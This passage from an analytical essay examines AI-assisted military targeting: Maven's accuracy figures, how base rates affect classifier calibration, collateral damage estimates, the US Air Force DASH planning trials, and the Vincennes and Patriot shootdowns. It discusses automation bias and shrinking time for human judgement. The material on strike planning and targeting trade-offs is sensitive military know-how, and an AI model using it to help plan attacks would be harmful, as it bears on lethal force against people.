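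Software calibrated in one place can be miscalibrated in another. Suppose engineers calibrated it on footage in which 20 percent of the objects were launchers, and the army now uses it where 1 percent are. The odds that an object is a launcher, before anyone looks at it, have fallen from 1:4 to 1:99, a factor of about 25. A score of 0.92 corresponds to odds of 11.5:1. Dividing those odds by 25 gives about 0.46:1, or a probability of 32 percent. The commander with a threshold of 0.90 would strike on the displayed score but hold fire on the corrected one. Even this correction assumes that launchers look the same in both places and that ordinary trucks do too, which is probably untrue.

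To make the correction, the officer also needs an estimate of how common launchers are in the area and a record of how often similar scores there have proved right. Without these, a score of 0.92 is useful mainly for ranking, since an object with that score is probably a better candidate than one at 0.60.

Calibration alone is also not enough. If 1 percent of objects are launchers, software that gave every object a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find a launcher. A useful classifier must also give launchers higher scores than other objects.

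To check calibration, testers collect all the objects with scores in a narrow band, say 0.90 to 0.95, and find out what share were launchers. This is simple on a test range, where the testers know what each vehicle is. In a war, a force is likely to learn more about the objects it strikes than about those it leaves alone, and wreckage doesn't always show what an object was.

### Maven's accuracy in the field

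The public figures on how well Maven recognises objects are few and old. In its first field trial, in the Middle East in December 2017, the software searched video from a small drone for people, cars and types of building. Defense One (2017) reported that it was right about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and around 80 percent after just over a week and a handful of software updates.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The tests in the two reports may have used different objects and conditions, so they don't show that Maven got worse. Both reports describe models that are at least two years old, and no newer independent figure appears to be public. CSIS says that by all accounts the platform's performance has improved dramatically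 since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no rate of correct identification. The scores of 97 and 48 percent from recent Air Force trials rate the validity of plans, not the identification of objects.

Even the old figures leave out how many ordinary trucks the software flagged, which is the number that matters most at a low base rate. "Right 60 percent of the time" could mean that the software found 60 percent of the objects or that 60 percent of its labels were correct, and neither would give that number.

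The comparison with analysts also somewhat understates the software's value. CSIS notes that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. A program that finds 60 percent of the launchers in video nobody would have watched improves the search. But the standard for approving a strike is much higher, and Maven's supporters have published nothing showing whether its labels meet it.

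### What causes civilian harm

CNA developed its method for studying civilian harm in earlier research on friendly fire, which covered simulated incidents in military test events and then real ones in the Iraq war that began in 2003. Its analysts reconstruct incidents from investigation reports, data from combat systems and outside accounts, and look for recurring causes. Lewis and Ilachinski draw on about 2,000 incidents from wars including those in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. A later summary, CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, sorts such incidents into 12 pathways to harm.

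The most important finding, from Lewis and Ilachinski, is that when the US military killed civilians in Afghanistan, it had mistaken them for the target about half the time. The military had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a real target. Commanders based the measures they introduced between 2006 and 2008 on this wrong assumption, and the number of incidents kept rising.

Some people were misidentified because of how they looked or behaved. In other cases, a surveillance crew correctly identified a fighter's vehicle, lost track of it and followed a civilian one instead. When the target was real, those harmed were often people whom nobody had seen in the building or who had walked into the area just before impact.

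In most of the cases that CNA reviewed, the people who decided to attack had not expected to harm civilians, so they had never weighed civilian lives against the military gain. Better information would have let them make that value judgement, which is probably the best argument for precision.

From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan changed its orders on air strikes and checkpoints in response to this analysis. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and continued to fall. Harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. These findings come from a before-and-after comparison, so other developments in the war may explain part of the fall, and the organisation that made the comparison had helped to design the changes. Most of the measures were changes in human practice. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected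 that they were laying a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to another viewpoint and saw that the diggers were children.

For AI, the two authors suggest four starting points:

- warning the crew when people or vehicles enter the target area shortly before a strike;
- comparing new images with those behind the casualty estimate, and pointing out changes such as extra cars beside a building;
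- warning that the vehicle under surveillance may no longer be the one that analysts first identified;
- recognising protective emblems such as the red cross and red crescent.

Drone operators often zoom in during the last moments before firing. This narrows their view, and they may miss someone walking towards the target. The warning about people entering the area addresses this weakness.

These are proposals, and the study does not measure whether any of them reduces harm, though it notes that the Australian armed forces had tested emblem recognition in the field. It also considers whether AI could have prevented the Kabul strike. The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's premises earlier that day. American analysts counted visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence against a driver, but had no comparable process for counting stops that suggested innocence. Software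 that kept a record of civilian and humanitarian sites might have given them reason for doubt, although the importance of that stop is easier to see in hindsight.

A protective alert can also be useful with far more false alarms than a target list can. If only 15 percent of a model's flags are right, nobody should bomb from its list of suspected launchers, but a crew with time to spare would do well to look again after every warning about people near a target, because a second look takes a minute and could save a child's life. The same model could therefore have a high cutoff for suspected launchers and a low one for suspected civilians. CSIS's account of Maven describes none of the four alerts, although it mentions automated counting of people and vehicles in an image, which is a step towards the first.

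### Estimating the harm and finding a better option

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of how much an attack would harm civilians and their property. In outline, planners mark the area that the weapon could affect, identify the buildings and people inside it, and estimate how many people will be there at the time of the attack.

The expected number of people killed or injured in the house behind the truck is the number who live there, times the chance that each is at home, times the chance that the blast kills or injures a person who is at home. The figures below are invented and assume a household of five.

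| Option | Chance each is at home | Chance the blast hurts someone at home | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at night | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Small bomb at night | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Large bomb at midday | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Small bomb at midday | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An officer who saw only the first row would have to choose between the port and the family. An officer who sees all four rows can look for an option that largely protects both. The officer still has to weigh the risks, because waiting until midday gives the launcher several more hours to fire, and the small bomb may fail to destroy it. A failed attack also makes a second one more likely. CNA found cases in which follow-up strikes harmed people who had rushed to help the wounded, because the new casualty estimate was inadequate.

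Precise figures can hide weaknesses in these estimates. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that an estimate describes one moment, and that there is no standard process for checking whether anything has changed before the weapon arrives. Early reports on the Minab school strike in Iran likewise attribute it to outdated intelligence. The estimates also rely on a standard statistical model based on routines that war disrupts. If a second family of six has taken shelter in the house and nobody goes out any more, all eleven people are at home at midday. Expected casualties from the small bomb are then 0.55, eleven times the figure on the officer's screen.

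According to the same study, militaries in 2022 were not using the results of actual strikes to calibrate these models. Nobody had therefore checked a forecast of 0.05 casualties against what happened in similar attacks. Doing so would require a reliable record of who died in past strikes, and the staff to keep it.

### What remains of the American programme

The Pentagon set out to build that capacity in 2022 through a program called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reports that the program's specialists watched who went in and out of a building, estimated how many civilians were nearby and asked whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes.

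Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the Pentagon's civilian protection programme in 2025. Its staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Central Command, which had told Hegseth that it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, had one left when the war with Iran began. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports on an unreleased Pentagon document about the programme's central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The office went from 40 people to nine during 2025, scrapped its database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant can help the remaining staff read faster, but it has less to learn from without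 the old records.

Hegseth had asked the top commanders beforehand, and all of them opposed the cuts. According to a Central Command memo quoted by ProPublica, the programme had "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". Another memo warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. The commanders had staff to protect, and the passages ProPublica quotes contain no figures. But the commanders also ran the strikes, and they were arguing against their superior's known wishes. The Army Department disagreed with them and called the programme redundant.

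In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed a partial revival, with a programme of 70 full-time staff. Fadel and Bowman reported that Hegseth had not approved it as of 31 August, and no later decision appears to be public. In September the United States did not attend a meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it had co-founded in 2023. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that the Pentagon declined to explain the absence, though a spokesperson had earlier said the department "remains committed" to its responsibilities in this area.

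The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports one defence official's argument that Maven gives civilians a "better layer of protection". That could be true of some tasks, such as spotting a car that has arrived since the last image. But the claim comes with no published comparison between Maven and the specialists, and a specialist could also tell a commander that a strike was a bad idea.

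### Whether more precise means more humane

If a strike will happen regardless, greater precision is almost always better for the people nearby. The effect over a whole campaign is less certain, because precision also changes which strikes officers approve.

The commander whose threshold rose from 0.90 to 0.93 because of the family next door held fire at an estimate of 0.92. If a smaller bomb cuts the expected harm to the family from 0.3B to 0.1B, where B is the benefit of hitting a launcher, the threshold falls to 0.91 and the commander attacks. The smaller bomb therefore exposes the family to some risk, whereas they would have been safe if only the larger one had been available.

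Over many strikes, this effect can outweigh the gain from each. CNA therefore distinguishes the number of incidents from the rate, which is the share of strikes that harm civilians. At a rate of 10 percent, 10 out of 100 strikes harm civilians. If better software halves the rate but the force makes 1,000 strikes, 50 harm civilians. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. With ten times as many strikes, the rate would have to fall by 90 percent to keep the number of harmful strikes level. CSIS gives no figures for the rate.

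Defenders of precision can reasonably reply that the additional strikes also do some good, or the commander would not have approved them. Destroying the launcher may save dock workers and soldiers, and the alternative to an air strike may be an artillery barrage or an assault on the town, either of which could kill more civilians. In Afghanistan, both the number of incidents and the rate fell, so more careful targeting need not increase overall harm. However, commanders there had decided to reduce civilian deaths and had ordered their forces to limit air strikes on houses.

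The effect of precision on total harm depends largely on what was limiting the number of strikes. If a force has a fixed list of targets or few bombs, better identification and smaller weapons should reduce the total harm. If officers were holding back because they doubted the targets and were concerned for people nearby, the same improvements will lead them to approve more attacks. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration broadened the categories of people and things that US forces may target and let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force. These policy changes could also increase the number of strikes, regardless of the software.

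Average rates can also hide where deaths are concentrated. The American air campaign in Yemen in the spring of 2025 killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes, according to figures from the monitoring group Airwars that ProPublica cites. An officer who refused those two strikes would have saved more people than a small improvement in every strike. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they knew of no military that chose equipment for its value in protecting civilians, and that armed forces had bought guided weapons to hit military targets more effectively. A military that did want equipment to protect civilians might start with the alert for people walking into the target area.

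## Speed and the time left for judgement

A warning that someone has walked into the target area is useful only if the crew still has time to call off the strike. Supporters of military AI promise more of this time, because software can do in seconds what takes a staff many minutes. But people mean different things by a faster decision. Preparation time is how long a staff or a program takes to gather information and work out a plan. Judging time is how long someone then has to weigh the plan before the chance to act passes. Tempo is the pace at which a force completes and repeats its decisions. When software cuts preparation time, a force can use each minute saved to lengthen judging time or to raise tempo, but not both.

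### A budget of 25 minutes

Suppose a drone spots the rocket launcher outside the day's plan, and analysts expect it to drive away in 25 minutes. If staff need 19 minutes to work out a strike, the officer has 6 minutes left to think about the family next door, compared with 24 if software works it out in 1 minute. The deadline is fictional, but the planning times are close to those the US Air Force reported from a trial in 2025.

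The launcher crews may adapt. If they learn to drive away within 5 minutes, the officer would have 4 minutes to think with the software, less than before it was introduced. A staff planning by hand would finish 14 minutes after the truck had gone, so the commander couldn't go back to the old method, even though the software would no longer give the officer more time to think.

The officer's own headquarters can have the same effect. If it assigns five launchers in the original 25 minutes and the software takes five minutes to plan the strikes, 20 minutes remain, or four for each launcher.

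| | Time available | Planning | Left to judge each strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| People plan one strike | 25 min | 19 min | 6 min |
| Software plans one strike | 25 min | 1 min | 24 min |
| Software plans one strike, enemy leaves sooner | 5 min | 1 min | 4 min |
| Software plans five strikes | 25 min | 5 min | 4 min |

The window can shrink a lot, or the workload grow, before the officer has less time for judgement than without the software. The software saves 18 minutes, so the window can shrink from 25 minutes to 7 before the time for judgement falls back to 6. If the window stays at 25 minutes, the officer can take on three launchers and still have over 7 minutes to judge each one. A fourth would cut that to just over 5.

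### The Air Force trials of 2025

The most detailed public figures on preparation time come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of US Air Force trials in Las Vegas. Companies and a team of military programmers spend a week or two writing software alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks. The battle managers then use the software in a simulated fight. Each trial covers one small part of the work. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, written by a reporter who watched part of the second trial.

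| Trial | The software's task | Speed | Quantity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Team's average decision time fell seven-fold | Three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times more options | Errors on par with people |
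| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people | No count published | Best system 97% viable and tactically valid, against 48% for people |

In DASH 1, the battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), by an Air Force public-affairs writer, reports that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone. The software's task included judging which actions were desirable, so the Air Force was, at least nominally, giving it part of the value judgement from the first trial on.

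DASH 2 produced the largest numbers, with two companies' programs each generating more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. At ten seconds per solution, an officer would need 50 minutes to read the roughly 300 solutions for a single problem. In practice, the officer reads the top of a ranked list, so the ranking largely determines which options the officer considers. DefenseScoop reports that the programs ranked options by the commander's intent and often gave reasons. Battle managers consider risk to civilians, among other things, when choosing a weapon, but neither account gives its weight in the rankings.

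One company's recommendations in DASH 2 were valid only about 70 percent of the time, though a single fix would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, roughly 90 of every 300 options would be useless or harmful. A participating captain told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. The speed figures are also rough. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the trials, said the tools were sixteen times faster, and one airman said the manual process took about ten minutes. Together, those figures imply about 38 seconds with the tools, but the official account gives less than ten seconds.

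DASH 3 moved from single weapons to whole plans. A bomber can approach a target along several routes, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, surveillance and suppression of air defences. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that six companies and one military team built software to generate such plans, and that American, Canadian and British personnel took part. One American lieutenant called some of the results "about 80% solutions", which gave the crew a starting point.

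### What these trials can't show

The 97 and 48 percent figures from DASH 3 compare machine plans with human plans. They don't measure how often people and software together chose a good plan, or whether people caught the bad ones. DASH 1 compared teams that had software with people alone, but the crews always worked without it first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the Dayton Daily News, in *Air Force advances AI tools*, that teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". The published results don't compare a team with the software working alone, so they can't support the claim that teams will outperform machines.

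The DASH 3 figures also compare the best of several programs with typical human performance. Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the software had other advantages. He said the organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but also had to plan with ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. People and programs received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people often forgot parts of it under pressure. The company that scored 97 percent had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its program could use them.

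A fairer test, with experienced planners on familiar problems, might therefore produce a much smaller gap. But real staffs do forget things under pressure, and a war would put them outside their normal training too. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can execute.

The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The Air Force ran the trials, scored the plans and announced the results, and its public accounts don't explain how the scorers defined a valid plan. Ohlund writes that the programs took into account risk, fuel, time, the mix of aircraft and the route. A plan can do well on all of these and still kill a family living next to a launcher in order to destroy it when it no longer matters. A low score for tactical validity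 also doesn't mean that the crews were poor judges of which attacks to make.

### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three tasks, so that the output of one program went into the next. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) that one tasking, or assigned problem, had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis was still under way but early trends showed faster decisions.

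A further DASH later in the year came closer to testing judgement, although Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which the service published on 8 September 2026, gives no performance figures. The organisers changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working, so a crew might have to drop a plan that had been lawful ten minutes earlier. Ohlund said that the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs "when there is no perfect answer". Air Force data on how often crews noticed a changed rule and abandoned a finished plan would be more informative about judgement than another measurement of planning speed.

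### Does the saved time go to judgement?

Dennis Williams, a Canadian captain who took part in DASH 3, hoped that AI would free up time "to focus on the human aspects of warfare". Annett and Giordano, writing for the US National Defense University, describe the Pentagon's aim in similar terms, as streamlining routine work so that people can concentrate on what matters most. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives compliance with the law of war as an example of what people could spend the time on, but adds "in a perfect world". The argument depends on five premises:

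1. Software shortens preparation, even after people have checked and corrected its output.
2. The time available for the decision does not shrink by as much as preparation does.
3. Commanders leave the saved time with the same decision instead of adding more decisions.
4. The officer understands the finished plan well enough to weigh it.
5. More time leads to a better judgement.

The trials support the claim about preparation, as far as a simulation can. But if a crew needs ten minutes to turn an "80% solution" into a usable plan, preparation takes 11 minutes instead of 1, and the officer in the example has 14 minutes left instead of 24.

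Whether the time left for judgement shrinks depends partly on the enemy. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes one view of war as an effort to shorten one's own decision cycle while disrupting or slowing the enemy's. If both sides buy planning software, each can use the time it saves to move sooner, which leaves the other less time to decide. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who predicted that algorithms will drive combat to "machine speed". It also cites some Chinese scholars' idea of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat outpaces human decisions. It warns that leaders who feared for their regime or their control of nuclear weapons might then strike first. A general who wants to give officers more time to think may feel unable to do so alone, because an enemy that spends less time thinking could act first.

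In a Brookings essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay question the common claim that AI will speed up combat, and suggest that AI-enabled conflicts could drag on with ambiguous results. Both the claim and their doubts could be right about different tasks. A ship's crew can't slow down an incoming missile, whereas an air force mostly sets its own deadlines for planned strikes on bridges and depots. If officers have too little time to judge whether to strike a depot, their own headquarters probably set the deadline too tight.

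That makes the pressure from superiors important, and the little evidence available suggests that they will use the saved time for more decisions rather than longer deliberation. Sochia's team could have spent an hour on one tasking, most of it arguing about the plan, but instead it completed five or six. This is one officer's report from a trial designed to increase speed, so it doesn't prove that crews would do the same in a war. But a real headquarters with a long list of targets has the same incentive. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, argues that under operational pressure, human judgement is increasingly treated as a "bottleneck to remove". The extra decisions may be worth making, for instance if they let a staff rescue more aircrews. How many decisions one person can make well is a separate question of scale.

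Understanding the plan takes time too. Planners who spend 19 minutes on routes and bombs also learn things such as why the midday option fell through or which building they couldn't identify. Someone who receives a finished plan has to spend part of the 24 minutes finding this out, or decide without it. In *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund told SIGNAL Media about an arrangement in which the computer makes, triages, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations, while people "just make some final decisions". Those people may have plenty of time, but the software has already set the priorities, which is a value judgement. An essay in the Army War College's War Room (2026) argues that the American model of human decision-making in AI-enabled war rests on unrealistic assumptions about how people will think. Experiments on automation bias test one such assumption,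 that people will check what the machine gives them.

As for the last premise, a few more minutes clearly help someone who would otherwise have no time. But the published DASH results don't show whether an officer judges better with 24 minutes than with 6.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

Air-defence crews have had to make decisions at close to machine speed for decades, and official investigations describe two cases in which crews made the wrong decision. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that goes through the captain's last minutes before firing in detail.

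The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran used for military and civilian flights. The airliner flew towards the ship at five or six miles a minute and did not answer warnings. The captain had less than five minutes to decide from the time he learned of it. His crew first labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". They changed the label to an F-14 fighter after a console registered a military identification signal. The signal may have come from another aircraft near the airfield, because the operator had to adjust the console by hand to keep following the airliner. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

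The captain received the correct altitude until about 20 seconds before the order to fire. Then a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was above 13,000 feet and had been climbing. The investigators could not explain the mistake. Aegis had worked as designed, and its sensor data were accurate.

Crowe wrote that the system's long-range radar normally gives operators more time to gather data and "make considered judgments". But so close to an airfield, it "could not lengthen the Captain's decision time". He recommended that the navy look at adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large display, so that a crew under fire would not have to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He thought it unlikely that the altitude report alone had determined the captain's decision, and he put most of the blame on Iran. The Los Angeles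 Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the investigators rejected Iran's accusation that the United States had shot the airliner down deliberately. Crowe was reviewing the conduct of his own country's navy, so his view that the errors mattered little deserves some caution.

Crowe's reasoning shows how much of the judgement was made before the five minutes began. After an attack on another American ship, the USS Stark, the military had revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. Crowe concluded that the captain would have had to treat a possibly hostile aircraft the same way as a known F-14. The people who wrote the rules had already decided what captains should do when in doubt, and this captain had little time to consider whether that decision suited an aircraft that might be full of passengers.

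### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews of the Patriot ground-based air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot battery tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response. According to a later official report covered by Fox News, Patriot also appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, which would mean that two of the eleven objects it shot down were friendly aircraft.

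The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from their computer, whereas the Patriot crews acted on a computer classification that was wrong. Patriot shows its conclusions to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, and exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them. It classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the crew believed their lives were in danger and had about a minute to decide.

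The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets, according to a SpaceNews report on the panel's summary. The panel also found that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

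Patriot is an example of automation momentum, the tendency of a partly automated process to continue towards action once it has started. By the time the crew sees a hostile icon, the computer has already detected, tracked and classified the object. The crew can easily go along with it, but to stop it they need a reason, which they have to find for themselves in about a minute. A Patriot in automatic mode fires if the crew can't decide, whereas in the 25-minute example the truck drives away if the officer can't decide.

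Software that needs a person's approval can produce a weaker form of this momentum. Once the plan is ready and the aircraft is turning towards the yard, an officer has to explain refusing the strike, but probably not approving it. *Patriot Wars* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends drawing on the long experience with such systems when designing new ones.

More time would probably have helped the crew of the Vincennes more than the Patriot crews. The correct altitude was in the ship's computer, and in another minute someone might have read it again. The Patriot crews saw a wrong icon, and their system could not draw on the sensors whose data might have contradicted it. They could have looked at the same screen for another ten minutes and still fired. An officer with 24 minutes to judge a strike needs something to check the plan against, such as a second drone pass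 or an analyst who knows the street.

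## Scale, as more data and as more decisions

More data behind each decision can inform a value judgement. It would give the officer with 24 minutes something to check the plan against, such as last week's satellite image of the house to consider along with the label on the truck. Supporters of military AI call this scale, but they also use the word when software lets a staff get through more targets in a day. When each person makes more decisions, each decision gets less attention, unless the software frees as much attention as the extra decisions use.

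### More data behind each decision

Armed forces collect far more data than they can look at. CSIS cites the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its satellite images. The company would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up, and it has launched more satellites since. Software that picks out the few images worth reviewing therefore adds information that no staff could have gathered by hand.

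Maven's 179 data sources, and Drew Cukor's estimate that gathering data used to take 97 percent of people's time, support the same argument. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between the eight or nine systems they needed to get from finding a target to acting on it. Analysts who no longer move detections by hand make fewer copying errors.

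The number of sources is a poor measure of what an officer knows. Suppose ten sources describe the yard, and eight took their description from a single 2015 database entry. The officer sees ten sources in agreement but has at most three independent ones. If the old entry is wrong, all eight are wrong, and their agreement makes the mistake look well established.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look at what more data could do outside targeting, in two case studies of software that nobody has yet built. The first is about ammunition, which artillery units will use up faster if Maven helps them fire faster. To resupply them, staff forecast what the guns will need, collect stock reports from every unit, draw up an order and plan the deliveries. The stock reports look up to 72 hours ahead and are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. The proposed software would keep a draft order up to date as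 the guns fired and plan routes much as a parcel company does. A commander would still decide when to send the order and how much danger the drivers should face.

The second case is the air tasking cycle, which routinely covers hundreds of targets. A late change can upset the rest of the plan, because moving an aircraft to a new target leaves a gap elsewhere. The two authors estimate that allocating aircraft now takes 12 to 18 hours. They think software could draft the allocation in minutes, and that the step might take a few hours with review and corrections. They would leave the choice of weapon for each target to experienced people, because they doubt software can make it reliably.

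In both cases, the main obstacle is access to the force's own data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a target that requires four cruise missiles of a type that only specially qualified pilots may fire. A squadron has two free pilots and two F-35s that can carry two missiles each. Software could assign them immediately if it had the record of what these pilots may fire, but the squadron keeps that record, so someone has to ask. Parcel companies already run scheduling software on this scale because they keep current records of their vehicles, warehouses and workers in one place. Military units often treat such records as their own and worry that others will misread them or find mistakes. A Pentagon review called for common data standards twenty years ago, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see relatively little progress since then on sharing information about ammunition stocks, drivers,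 pilots and spare parts.

These benefits are projections, but the reasoning behind them is fairly convincing. A commander who learns the evening before that the ships have left the port could send the aircraft somewhere more useful. Planners can currently make a few such changes overnight, but not dozens. More data would widen the range of choices without requiring faster decisions. The study notes that a logistics staff could also use the time it saves to respond sooner, so the gain for judgement depends, as in planning a strike, on how the staff uses that time.

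### Outdated records and no-strike lists

A no-strike list names places that a force must not attack, such as hospitals and schools. When new information shows that a target belongs on the no-strike list, staff should move it there from the target list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that headquarters often work on separate copies of these lists, because classification rules and poor communications keep them from sharing one file. A planner with an outdated copy of either list can send aircraft to attack a place that another headquarters has already put on the no-strike list.

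A single shared record would largely solve this problem. It would not help with an entry that is wrong in every copy, and it might make the error harder to notice, since no other headquarters would have a different version to compare. The two authors also warn that people may check less themselves if they believe the software "already cross-checks everything".

One remedy is to give each entry an expiry date, after which nobody can use it until an analyst has compared it with a recent image. Suppose a force keeps 1,000 targets on file, wants to recheck each one every six months and needs half an hour per check. That is five or six checks a day, which would take one analyst less than three hours. With 10,000 targets, the checks would take about 27 hours a day, which is full-time work for four analysts. This costs little compared with a missile, but the analysts would have to do the work in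 peacetime, when there is little pressure to keep the list accurate.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

Most claims that AI lets fewer people handle more targets go back to Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments. The corps first tried the Maven software in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Since then, developers have revised it in 90-day cycles alongside the soldiers who use it. The exercises start with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

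In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reports that the corps needed only about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in American history, had the support of more than 2,000. Her account draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise.

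The comparison is better evidence about the labour of processing targets than about the choice among them. Probasco does not publish the measure of performance because the system is in operational use. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps at the time, judged the project's progress by the efficiency of targeting. No one lives near the targets used in an exercise, so an officer who approves the wrong one learns much less about the mistake than an officer in a war would.

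If Cukor's estimate is even roughly right, removing clerical work does not account for a hundredfold cut in staff. If 2,000 people spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, they did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Software that gathered all the data could therefore reduce the cell to 60 people without any loss of human analysis. A cell of 20 can do only a third as much, so the software must also be doing some of the analysis, or each target gets less of it. This is only an illustration, because the 2,000 and the 3 percent come from different settings and many of the 2,000 were probably not analysts.

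A small cell also has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong. Soldiers in the exercises saw that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. To notice a drop like that, someone has to look closely at a fair number of the labels.

### The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour

Probasco also reports that army leaders hope firing units will one day make 1,000 high-quality decisions on the battlefield in an hour. She does not report that any unit has done so. The number includes decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one.

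If n people make D decisions an hour, and k of them must consider each one, then each person has

3,600n / (kD) seconds per decision.

Twenty people making 1,000 decisions an hour have 72 seconds for each if one person sees it, and 36 seconds if two must agree.

| Arrangement, at 1,000 decisions an hour | Time per person for each decision |
|---|---|
| 20 people, one sees each decision | 72 seconds |
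| 20 people, two must agree | 36 seconds |
| 4 of the 20 may approve, one sees each decision | 14 seconds |
| 2,000 people, one sees each decision | 2 hours |

The table assumes that people take no breaks and have no other work. There are few military lawyers and senior officers, so the third row may be the most realistic for decisions that need their authority.

The average time per candidate can be misleading, because people don't have to divide their time equally. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 candidates are obviously haystacks and buses, and that a person can dismiss each in 10 seconds. That uses 9,000 of the 72,000 seconds that 20 people have in an hour, which leaves ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. A force could therefore reach the goal and still give hard cases more than the six minutes the officer had in the earlier example.

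This works only if the cases reviewed quickly are the easy ones. If the staff approves 900 targets in 10 seconds each because their records look clear, and saves its time for 100 doubtful ones, it will take only 10 seconds to approve an old mistake that was recorded with confidence. Such errors are especially hard to catch because nothing on the screen marks the record as doubtful.

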